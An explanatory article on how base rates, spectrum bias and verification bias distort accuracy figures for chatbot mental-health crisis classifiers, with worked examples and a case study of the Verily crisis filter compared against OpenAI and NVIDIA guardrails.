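# Spectrum bias and base rates in evaluating conversational safety classifiers

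## What these classifiers detect and how diagnostic accuracy is measured

A conversational safety classifier is a model that reads conversations between people and AI chatbots and labels those that show a defined risk. It may be a general language model working from a prompt. Chatbot companies use these classifiers to find users who may be suicidal, whose chatbot may be feeding a delusion, or who may have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Developers measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on examples already labeled correctly and counting the errors. The result depends on where the examples came from, how common the risk is among them and who decided the labels, so a figure that is correct for the test can be wrong for live use. Medicine has had this problem with blood tests, scans and smears for decades, and most of the terms used to describe it come from medicine.

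### What a flag sets off

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for suicide and self-harm. When this classifier flags a conversation, a banner points the user to a helpline or trained professional. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the classifier is separate from Claude, and a user who has seen the banner will not see it again for about two hours. Anthropic would rather show the banner to someone who doesn't need support than miss someone who could use it.

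A flag can also change which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer on the context before replying. OpenAI later reported that this routing was in use. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison that the routing works message by message and that the switch is temporary.

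The most consequential flags bring in other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case and decides whether to notify that contact. A false positive here takes up reviewers' time and may alarm a family, whereas a user can dismiss an unneeded banner.

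Detecting a risk and responding well to it are different abilities, so a good score on one is no evidence about the other. A classifier may correctly flag a suicidal message that the chatbot then handles badly, or miss one that the chatbot handles well. The percentages in Anthropic's account of its safeguards all measure the quality of Claude's replies, not how often the classifier is right. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

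### Three target conditions

The target condition is what the classifier is meant to detect. Crisis means signs that a user is considering, planning or intending suicide or self-harm. Delusion reinforcement is an exchange in which the user voices a belief that has lost contact with reality and the chatbot affirms it or builds on it. Emotional dependence is a pattern of use, which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI also tracks signs of possible psychosis and mania in the user, which overlap with delusion reinforcement but can be present even when the chatbot responds well.

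Small differences in how the target is defined change what counts as an error. Anthropic's classifier flags possible suicidal ideation and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide. A flag on a short story is correct if the target is "conversation about suicide" but a false alarm if it is "user at risk". Accuracy also depends on whether the unit of analysis is a message, a conversation or a user over some period. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look harmless alone but alarming beside an earlier chat. A classifier can therefore label a message correctly and still misjudge the user.

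### The two-by-two table

Suppose a crisis classifier reads 1,000 conversations, and clinicians then read all 1,000 without seeing its output. The clinicians' judgement is the reference standard, the best available way to decide whether the target condition is present. The clinicians find a crisis in 50 conversations. The classifier flagged 45 of those and 38 of the other 950.

| | Crisis present | Crisis absent | Total |
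|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 (true positives) | 38 (false positives) | 83 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 912 (true negatives) | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 45/50, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 912/950, or 96%. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate, here 4%.
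- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 45/83, or 54%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that are non-cases: 912/917, or 99.5%.

Accuracy, the share of all conversations that the classifier labels correctly, is 957/1,000, or 95.7%. It is a poor measure of performance when cases are rare. A program that flagged nothing would score 95% on the same conversations.

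### From prevalence to precision

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all items that are true cases, and in the example it is 5%. Precision follows from it in two steps. The share of all conversations that are true cases and draw a flag is sensitivity × prevalence, or 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The share that are non-cases and draw a flag anyway is the false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence), or 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. Every flag falls into one of these two groups, so:

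precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 96% throughout, the formula gives very different results as cases become rarer.

| Prevalence | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 91% |
| 5% | 54% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 19% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.99% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of cases and non-cases would measure a precision of 96%. If one live conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, the same classifier raises about 44 false alarms for each true one. Its negative predictive value is very high at that prevalence, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

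The same relation is shorter in odds, the number of cases for each non-case:

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag counts as evidence. Here it is 0.90/0.04, or 22.5. A flag therefore changes the odds from 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, to 22.5 to 19, which equals the 45 to 38 in the table. At a prevalence of one case in 1,000, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 999, and with 90% sensitivity that requires a false-positive rate below about 0.09%. The corresponding figure for an unflagged conversation is the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is about 0.10 in the example.

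### Why sensitivity and specificity move

These calculations held sensitivity and specificity constant while prevalence fell, as evaluators often do. They reason that adding more non-cases of the same kind changes neither measure, because sensitivity is calculated only from the 50 conversations with a crisis and specificity only from the 950 without. But a population in which cases are rarer usually contains different kinds of cases and non-cases.

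Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on how many people are near the line between having a condition and not having it. Many conditions run along a continuum from clear absence to clear presence, and because every test has some error, it is most likely to misclassify people near that line. In one simulation, they shifted the average level of a trait without moving the threshold for disease. Likelihood ratios changed tenfold, and sensitivity and specificity varied by 30%. In a second simulation, most ill and healthy people fell into two well-separated groups. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% instead of 85%, and specificity was 99% instead of 95%.

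Conversations fall on a similar continuum. Some messages are easy to classify, such as one that names a suicide method and a date or one that asks for a soup recipe. Harder cases include song lyrics, a bitter joke about work, a novelist's draft, and a question from someone whose brother died by suicide. Almost any classifier will look good on a test set with few of these harder cases.

The idea goes back to 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein published *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They argued that a study needs a broad range of both diseased and non-diseased patients, since otherwise a test may seem better than it is at ruling disease in and at ruling it out. They also warned against letting the test result influence the diagnosis used to judge it. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer, and the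 nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Both had seemed promising at first but later proved disappointing, and Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that better study design might have prevented this. They did not use the term "spectrum bias", but it grew out of their paper. In its general sense, it means the error from evaluating a test on a mix of cases and non-cases that differs from the mix on which it will be used.

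Researchers risk this error when they collect known cases from one place and known non-cases from another, which is called a two-gate or diagnostic case-control design. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. The design also cannot measure precision directly, because the researchers set the ratio of cases to controls.

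Estimates of precision can still be too high after correcting for prevalence, as a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues shows. A family doctor wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. The first study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and it reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. At a prevalence of 10%, those figures give a precision of 78%, meaning that 78% of positive results are correct. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a precision of only 50% at the same prevalence. A doctor who relied on the first study would therefore prescribe too many antibiotics, even when using the correct base rate.

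### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) defines a spectrum effect as any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients. The effect becomes a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios also differ, because applying one group's figures to another then gives the wrong probability of disease after a test result. The distinction matters because sensitivity and specificity can change in opposite directions and leave a likelihood ratio roughly unchanged. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" for all such variation because they consider it inherent in testing.

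Elie and Coste applied their definitions to the cervical smear test, using data from 1,781 women who had also had the reference examination. Among women attending routine screening, the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal result, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 60%. The positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the clinics, so the difference between the two groups was a bias under their definitions. Age affected sensitivity and specificity in routine readings but had no independent influence on the likelihood ratios, so it was only an effect.

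By their numbers, about 5% of the screened women had disease, and a positive smear raised that probability to roughly 41%. Using the likelihood ratio from the referral clinics would have given about 12%. An unsuitable sample can therefore make a positive result look weaker as well as stronger. Part of the difference came from how pathologists read the slides. When they didn't know the patient's history, the setting no longer had an independent effect on the likelihood ratios.

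### When the test decides what gets checked

Verification bias is a second kind of error, which arises when the classifier's output affects which items reviewers check against the reference standard. In the invented example, clinicians read all 1,000 conversations, but this is expensive, and a company may prefer to have them read mainly the flagged ones. Begg and Greenes published the standard statistical treatment of this bias, including a way to correct for it, in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (1983).

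Suppose the clinicians read all 83 flagged conversations and a random fifth of the 917 unflagged ones. On average, they would find one of the five missed crises and about 182 of the 912 true negatives. If they counted only the conversations they read, they would report a sensitivity of 45/46, or 98%, and a specificity of 182/220, or 83%. The true values are 90% and 96%. As Pavlou and colleagues describe, this error usually makes sensitivity too high and specificity too low. Precision would still be correct because the clinicians read every flagged conversation.

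### How much study design matters

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known attempt to measure these distortions. The researchers took 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests from published meta-analyses and used regression to compare studies of the same test with and without particular shortcomings. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight of their quality criteria.

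Lijmer and colleagues measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. For the invented classifier, that is (45/5) / (38/912), or 216. The relative diagnostic odds ratio compares studies that have a given flaw with studies that don't, by dividing the first group's diagnostic odds ratio by the second's. They found that several flaws inflated the diagnostic odds ratio.

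| Feature of the study | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Diseased group and separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) |
| Different reference tests for positive and negative results | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) |
| No description of the criteria for the test | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) |
| No description of the population | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) |
| Readers of the reference test knew the test result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) |

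The two-gate design inflated the diagnostic odds ratio the most, by a factor of 3.0. If the invented classifier's odds ratio tripled while its specificity stayed at 96%, its sensitivity would not triple but would rise from 90% to about 96%, and it would miss fewer than half as many cases. The associations between missing descriptions and accuracy estimates are part of the argument for reporting checklists.

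These are averages over many kinds of medical test, so they don't give a correction factor for any particular one. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) repeated the study on later meta-analyses and found that the size of the effects varied from one situation to another. There is therefore no basis for dividing a chatbot classifier's odds ratio by three. The ranking of suspected design flaws still applies to these classifiers, with separately collected cases and controls at the top.

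### The rule of three

Small tests sometimes produce no errors. In that case, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true error rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n passes about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

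A classifier that flags all 30 crisis messages in a test may still miss up to 10% of such messages. If it flags none of 600 harmless messages, its false-positive rate may still be as high as 0.5%. At that rate, with 90% sensitivity and one crisis message in every 1,000, its precision would be only 15%. The uncertainty is greatest in audits of unflagged conversations. If reviewers read 300 of these at random and find no missed crises, up to 1% of unflagged conversations could still be missed crises, or 1,000 in a pool of 100,000. If the classifier caught 500 true cases in the same period, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

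The calculation assumes independent draws. Three hundred messages from ten users provide less information than 300 messages from 300 users, because one person's messages resemble each other. The bound also applies only to the population that supplied the examples. If a classifier flags all of 30 invented crisis messages, the result limits its likely miss rate only for messages invented in the same way, and real users may write differently.

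## The Verily crisis filter: how a curated test set raises measured accuracy

Verily Life Sciences, a health technology company, built a classifier that looks for signs of crisis in text messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health Crises* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it caught 99% of crisis messages and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. Those figures come from a curated test set, in which the examples were written or selected for testing instead of sampled from live use. On a second set of messages, the same filter's false-positive rate was 18 times higher.

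Eight of the nine authors worked for Verily, which funded the study. The research newsletter Inflection Weekly (*Issue #001*, 2026) lists a later version in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* with the same headline figures.

### The filter and its test set

The filter is a GPT-type language model with a detailed prompt. It first checks whether a message shows a crisis. If so, it assigns one or more of eight types: abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behavior, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence toward others. This target condition is much wider than suicide risk. For example, a message from someone whose carer leaves them without food counts as a crisis here, though a suicide classifier should not flag it.

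Real crisis messages are private and hard to obtain, so the team used language models to write 1,800 artificial messages. Half were crisis messages, with 100 for each of the eight types and 100 that mixed types. The other half were routine health messages, such as those about appointments, insurance, lab results, medication pickups and diet. This is a two-gate design because the team produced cases and non-cases separately and fixed their numbers in advance.

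The messages look like real texting. About 56% contain mistakes in spelling, grammar or punctuation, 46% use shorthand such as "u" for "you", and 13.5% include emojis or similar symbols. These features are about as common in the crisis half as in the other half, so a classifier could not use them to pick out the crises.

The crisis messages vary much less in content. In 91.1% of them, the writer states the risk explicitly. The other 8.9% are ambiguous, such as one from a person who feels they are always walking on eggshells around a man who scares them. Slang or coded language appears in 8.6% of the crisis messages, including both explicit and ambiguous ones.

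Two licensed clinicians, who also co-wrote the paper, labeled every message independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.99, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With equal numbers of crises and non-crises, this means they disagreed on only about nine of the 1,800 messages. The labels are therefore reliable, but the set contained almost no messages on which two clinicians might reasonably differ.

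### Results on two sets of messages

On its own test set, the filter missed nine of the 900 crises and wrongly flagged seven of the 900 other messages, for a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. The filter was less accurate at sorting crises into types. Of the 898 messages it flagged, 88 had at least one wrong or missing type, and sensitivity for individual types ranged from 88.0% for eating-disorder behavior to 99.2% for violence.

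*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes the second set, which came from the chipmaker NVIDIA and contains 34,248 items for training and testing guardrails. Guardrails are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content. The prompts came from four public collections, including one of "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. At least three annotators labeled each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time.

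Nelson and colleagues selected 794 mental health messages from this dataset, focusing on its category for suicide and self-harm. Two clinicians reviewed NVIDIA's labels and changed about 7% of them, which left 397 crises and 397 non-crises. The Verily filter missed seven of the crises, for a sensitivity of 98.2%. But it wrongly flagged 56 of the non-crises, so its specificity was only 85.9%.

A flag was therefore much weaker evidence of a crisis on the second set. The positive likelihood ratio fell from about 127 to about 7, which makes the difference a spectrum bias under Elie and Coste's definitions.

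### How easy examples raise both measures

The sensitivity measured on a test set is an average of the filter's sensitivity to each kind of crisis in the set, weighted by the number of cases of each kind. The Verily set has about 820 explicit crises and 80 ambiguous ones. A filter that caught every explicit crisis and missed every ambiguous one would still have a measured sensitivity of 91%.

The Verily filter did better than that, but Nelson and colleagues don't report its sensitivity separately for explicit and ambiguous messages. All nine misses could be among the 80 ambiguous messages, which would mean the filter missed about 11% of ambiguous crises. If half of the crises in live use were ambiguous, its sensitivity would then be about 94%, and it would miss nearly six times as many crises as the test suggests. Nelson and colleagues note in their introduction that people often communicate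 distress indirectly, so the test set's 91% share of explicit statements is probably higher than the share in live use.

Specificity is an average in the same way. A question about an insurance claim has almost nothing in common with a message about wanting to die, so even a short keyword list would separate many such pairs. Adding more insurance questions to the test would make the specificity estimate more precise but no more informative about difficult messages.

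A small share of difficult non-cases can more than triple the false-positive rate. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.8% of ordinary messages, as it did in the Verily test, but 40% of messages that mention death or self-harm without any crisis. If such messages make up 5% of all non-crises, the overall false-positive rate is 0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.8%. Most of the false alarms then come from that 5%, and the Verily set has hardly any such messages.

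### The missing middle

The messages missing from the set are those that share the vocabulary of a crisis but differ in who is at risk, when, or how seriously the writer means it:

- Grief: a widow writes that she just wants to be with her husband again.
- Fiction: a screenwriter asks whether the last scene before a character's suicide is believable.
- Dark humour: a student writes that the chemistry final is going to finish him off.
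- Past ideation: a man who was suicidal in his twenties asks whether he should tell his new doctor.
- Worry about a friend: a teenager asks what to say to a classmate who has started cutting herself.

Some of these messages come from people in danger. The widow may be planning her death, and the teenager may be asking about herself. A clinician would often want to ask a question before deciding, but a classifier that reads a single message cannot. A test set that leaves out these ambiguous messages can hide missed crises as well as false alarms.

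Developers of mental health chatbots know about this problem. Sword Health, a digital health company, argues that general guardrails detect sensitive topics but do not assess whether someone is at risk. It says its own classifiers, called MindGuard, separate harm that requires action from ordinary therapeutic conversation. Sword Health has a product to promote, but a set of insurance questions and explicit threats cannot test whether a classifier makes that distinction.

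The NVIDIA messages probably included more borderline cases than the Verily messages did. This is a likely explanation for the lower specificity on the NVIDIA set, but the study did not test it directly. NVIDIA's annotators had seen something worrying in at least 29 of the 397 non-crises, which they labeled "unsafe" before the clinicians changed the label. Nelson and colleagues don't describe the subjects of the other non-crises or of the 56 false positives. Length is another possible reason for the errors, since the NVIDIA messages averaged 71 words and the longest had 1,963, whereas the Verily messages averaged 18 words and none had more than 99.

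### Why the effect has no fixed direction

Nelson and colleagues also ran two general-purpose guardrails on both sets. OpenAI's moderation model flags text and images under 13 categories of policy violation, and NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail uses 23 risk categories.

| Classifier | Sensitivity, Verily set | Sensitivity, NVIDIA messages | Specificity, Verily set | Specificity, NVIDIA messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
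| Verily filter | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 41.9% | 88.2% | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 75.9% | 90.7% | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The Verily set does not seem to be simply easier, since not all three classifiers did better on it. OpenAI's classifier had higher specificity on the Verily set, with one false positive in 900 compared with 40 in 397 on the other set, but its sensitivity was more than twice as high on the other set. NVIDIA's guardrail did better on both measures on the other set.

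Much of the rise in OpenAI's sensitivity comes from differences in the risk categories the two datasets cover. The researchers counted any flag from OpenAI's model as a detection, but the model is only partly designed to detect many of Verily's crisis types, or not designed to detect them at all. It flagged 9.7% of the messages about neglect and 20.8% of those about psychosis, but 91.6% of those about violence toward others. The NVIDIA messages focused on suicide and self-harm, which the model does cover.

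A fairer comparison uses only the matching types in the Verily set, where the model flagged 67.5% of suicide messages and 70.2% of self-harm messages, still below the 88.2% of NVIDIA messages it flagged. The mismatch in categories therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the rise. The rest may come from wording. OpenAI built the model to detect content that breaks its policies, and prompts meant to provoke a chatbot may look more like such content than a distressed patient's short text does, which would make them easier for this model in particular.

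NVIDIA's guardrail had an advantage on the second set because NVIDIA had trained it on some of those messages. Nelson and colleagues warn that its result on that set may not generalize to new messages.

The guardrail's poor specificity on the Verily set is stranger, since it flagged 220 of 900 routine health messages. Ghosh and colleagues list privacy and unauthorized advice among the risk categories for NVIDIA's dataset. A question about lab results might fall under one of these, and flagging it would then be correct under NVIDIA's categories even though Verily's test counts it as a false positive.

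The Verily filter had its own advantage on the first set because the same team defined the eight crisis types, produced the messages and built the filter to find those types. Nelson and colleagues therefore call this test an internal evaluation and the test on NVIDIA's messages an external evaluation.

### Precision at a prevalence of 2%

Half of the messages in each set were crises. At that prevalence, the Verily filter's precision was 99.2% on its own set and 87.5% on the NVIDIA messages. In the paper's projections to lower prevalences, including 2%, the gap between the two sets is far larger.

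The projection uses the formula from the previous section. With the results from the Verily set, precision at 2% is:

(0.990 × 0.02) / (0.990 × 0.02 + 0.008 × 0.98) = 71.6%

With the results from the NVIDIA messages, it is:

(0.982 × 0.02) / (0.982 × 0.02 + 0.141 × 0.98) = 12.4%

In 10,000 messages containing 200 crises, the filter would catch about 197 of the crises under either set of results. It would raise about 80 false alarms according to the first set and about 1,380 according to the second. A team that hired reviewers based on the first figure would have far too few. Precision falls further when crises make up less than 2% of messages.

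The choice of test set also changes which classifier looks best.

| Classifier | Projected precision at 2%, Verily set | Projected precision at 2%, NVIDIA messages |
|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 71.6% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 89.5% | 15.1% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 6.0% | 14.0% |

On the Verily set, OpenAI's model has about 15 times the precision of NVIDIA's guardrail, but on the NVIDIA messages the three classifiers are too close to rank. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will produce many false alarms when crises are rare, and that a person should review the alerts. The results on either set support that conclusion. Their claim that the filter's performance generalizes is harder to accept, because its specificity did not hold up on the second set, though its sensitivity did.

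The 12.4% figure isn't an estimate for live use either. Most messages to a general chatbot have nothing to do with mental health, so the filter's specificity there could be well above 85.9%. Specificity could be lower on a service where people go to talk about their feelings, because grief and past ideation would be more common. Live use also involves whole conversations, while both test sets consisted of single messages. Nelson and colleagues expect performance to drop in longer exchanges.

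Other developers report precision directly from a curated test set. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* describes a crisis detector tested on 104 crisis messages and 74 others, a mix of general health questions and synthetic inputs. Its precision was 98%, which the paper presents as a low rate of false alarms. But 58% of the test messages were crises. If only 2% were, precision would be below 40%, assuming the same sensitivity of 83% and false-positive rate of about 3%.

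### The case for curated sets

Privacy is the most obvious reason to write test messages. People in crisis tell chatbots things they may have told nobody else, and few of them have agreed to let researchers read or publish what they wrote. An artificial set avoids this problem, and a developer can share it so others can check the results.

Curated sets are also useful early in development. A team that changes its prompt every day needs a quick, repeatable test, and a fixed set shows whether a new version misses something the old one caught. Paying clinicians to read thousands of live conversations would make little sense for a classifier that cannot yet detect a plain statement of suicidal intent.

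Labeling a random sample of messages can be impractical when crises are rare. If 2% of messages were crises, a team would have to label about 45,000 to find as many crises as Verily's 900. If one message in 1,000 were a crisis, the team would have to label about 900,000.

Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty. *A directly comparative two-gate case–control diagnostic accuracy study* (Ukoumunne, Hyde and colleagues, 2017) compared two hearing tests for children starting school in England. About 0.5% of children that age have a hearing impairment, so the researchers would have had to recruit 16,000 children to find the 80 cases they wanted. Instead, they recruited 75 children with known impairments from audiology services and 240 from ordinary schools.

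The pure tone screen, the test already in use, had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 82.2%. HearCheck, a newer handheld device, had a sensitivity of 89.0% and a specificity of 86.5%. Ukoumunne and colleagues acknowledge that the design might exaggerate the accuracy of both tests. In their data, impaired ears that failed both tests had an average hearing level of 48 decibels, compared with 28 for those that passed at least one (higher numbers mean worse hearing). Severe cases were easier to detect, so recruiting more of them from clinics would raise sensitivity.

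The researchers used a full hearing assessment as the reference standard for both groups, rather than assuming that every child from a school could hear normally, and found 48 impaired ears among children with no known problem. Anyone who builds a crisis test from separate sources can take the same precaution by having clinicians judge every message on its content, as Nelson and colleagues did.

Ukoumunne and colleagues also argue that the two-gate design does less harm to a comparison between two tests, because it should exaggerate the accuracy of both. Chris Hyde, a co-author of the study, and three colleagues defended the design on similar grounds in a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to keep two-gate studies available for mainstream research but advised caution about the exact size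 of any difference between tests.

This defence works well for two hearing tests that both play tones to a child and record whether the child responds, but less well for crisis classifiers built to detect different things. On Verily's non-crisis messages, NVIDIA's guardrail raised 220 false alarms and OpenAI's model raised one. On NVIDIA's non-crisis messages, they raised 45 and 40 respectively. The choice of messages affected the two classifiers differently, so the comparison between them was no more reliable than their separate scores.

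A curated set can still show that a classifier is unfit for a purpose. OpenAI's moderation model missed about a third of Verily's suicide messages, even though most crises in the set were explicit, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone to detect suicide risk in text messages. A high score is weaker evidence of fitness. It shows that the classifier recognizes plainly stated crises, handles misspellings and shorthand, and usually doesn't flag routine health questions. Results on deliberately difficult examples can add to this evidence, but the false alarm rate in live use has to be measured on live messages.

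Verily accepts that this further work is necessary. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, it recommends monitoring safety and performance in real use, and in the paper it recommends validating the filter on patient data before anyone deploys it in healthcare.

### Sampling from public datasets

Researchers can avoid writing their own examples by sampling from existing text. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) combined 12 public mental health datasets, including counseling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. They drew 2,046 of the resulting 239,606 user inputs at random, mainly to test how well chatbots reply to people in crisis. About 60% of the sampled inputs involved no crisis.

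The crises and non-crises in this sample come from the same pool, so many of the non-crises are also about mental health. Borderline messages seem to be much more common than in the Verily set. Four experts labeled a separate sample of 206 inputs with only moderate agreement (kappa of about 0.55). Part of the gap from Verily's 0.99 comes from the harder task of choosing among seven labels instead of two. But the experts also often disagreed about whether there was a crisis at all. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time.

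The sample has two weaknesses as a test for classifiers. The language model GPT-4o mini labeled the 2,046 inputs, so a classifier's score on them would measure its agreement with that model, not with clinicians. The mix of inputs also depends on which datasets happened to be available. One of the largest sources was a collection of about 66,000 items on suicidal ideation, and another contributed about 100,000 synthetic items. About 40% of the inputs are crises, a share that no general chatbot is likely to see, although Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues write that the mix "mirrors real-world prevalence".

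## Simulated and deliberately difficult tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Spring Health

Easy examples made the Verily filter look more accurate than it was on harder messages. A developer can also lower its system's score by filling a test with conversations the system is likely to handle badly. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from such tests. Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care through employers, has published a test in which a language model plays the user, and nine in ten of the simulated users are at some risk of suicide. The failure rate on such a test may be much higher than in live use.

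Most of these tests grade a chatbot's replies rather than a classifier's flags, but they have the same sampling problem. The share of conversations in which the chatbot replied acceptably, like the share of crises that a classifier flagged, depends on the mix of easy and hard examples the developer chose. The tests also rely on a kind of classifier, since an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade conversations in place of a human reviewer) usually decides whether a reply was acceptable.

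### OpenAI's hard conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI reported how an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had changed its replies to people in distress. Part of the evidence came from "offline evaluations", structured tests that OpenAI runs before releasing a model. These tests used more than 1,000 conversations on each of three subjects. OpenAI selected the conversations adversarially, looking for ones likely to draw a bad reply, and an automated grader checked whether the model's replies complied with the company's guidelines.

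| Subject | Compliance, previous GPT-5 | Compliance, new GPT-5 | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in failures in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The fourth column can be calculated from the second and third. On psychosis and mania, for example, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

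OpenAI wanted tests that its models could not yet pass almost perfectly, so that it could keep measuring progress. It warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average live use, so the 27% does not mean that the previous model mishandled nearly three-quarters of live conversations about psychosis or mania.

A random sample would make progress hard to see. Suppose a model fails in 1% of live conversations on a subject, and an update cuts that rate by 65%. A random sample of 1,000 such conversations would contain about ten failures before the update and three or four after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

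A model's score can depend as much on how hard the test is as on how good the model is. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives further results for the same two versions. The previous version scored 87% on a set about the intent to self-harm, 81% on one about instructions for self-harm and 99% on one that combined text with images. The table gives a fourth score for that version on the same broad subject, 77%. The sets cover different requests and may apply different criteria, so none of the four scores is the model's true success rate on self-harm.

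### Testing a new model on an old model's failures

According to the addendum, OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. That choice lowers the older model's score and can exaggerate the newer model's improvement.

Two equally good models might each fail in 1% of conversations, but never in the same ones. If a developer tested both on 1,000 of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%. The first model might do better on a second attempt, because a chatbot's replies vary from run to run and some of its failures were bad luck. This is a form of regression to the mean, in which things selected for an extreme result tend to look more ordinary when measured again.

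OpenAI's figures are consistent with its tests somewhat exaggerating the improvement. Failures fell by 89% on the mental health test and 94% on the emotional reliance test, compared with an estimated 65% and 80% in live use. On suicide and self-harm, the two figures are close. The larger gains on the first two tests may also be due to OpenAI training the new model on similar cases. The live estimates are uncertain because they depend on finding rare conversations, and the suicide estimate covers a period when OpenAI was also adding other safeguards.

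Clinicians separately judged difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, though they did not always agree on which replies were undesirable. All the evidence favours the new model, but the size of the improvement depends on the conversations and the comparison model.

### Hard cases and ordinary chats in 2026

OpenAI published another set of results in May 2026, for an update meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that builds up gradually. One addition was the safety summary, a short note about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. In challenging tests with one long conversation, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations, the rate for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm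 and by 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before the update. If the 50% is a relative gain, the success rate could have risen from 60% to 90%, with the chatbot still failing in 10% of the test conversations, or from 20% to 30%, with it still failing in 70%.

For ordinary chats, OpenAI compared replies written with and without the safety summaries and found no meaningful difference in which ones users preferred. This is some evidence that the summaries do not make ChatGPT worse in general, but it does not measure the false-positive rate. If the summaries made ChatGPT wrongly suspicious in one ordinary chat in 1,000, a preference test could easily miss the problem, yet it would affect 100,000 chats in every 100 million.

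The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages don't show how often a summary describes a nonexistent risk.

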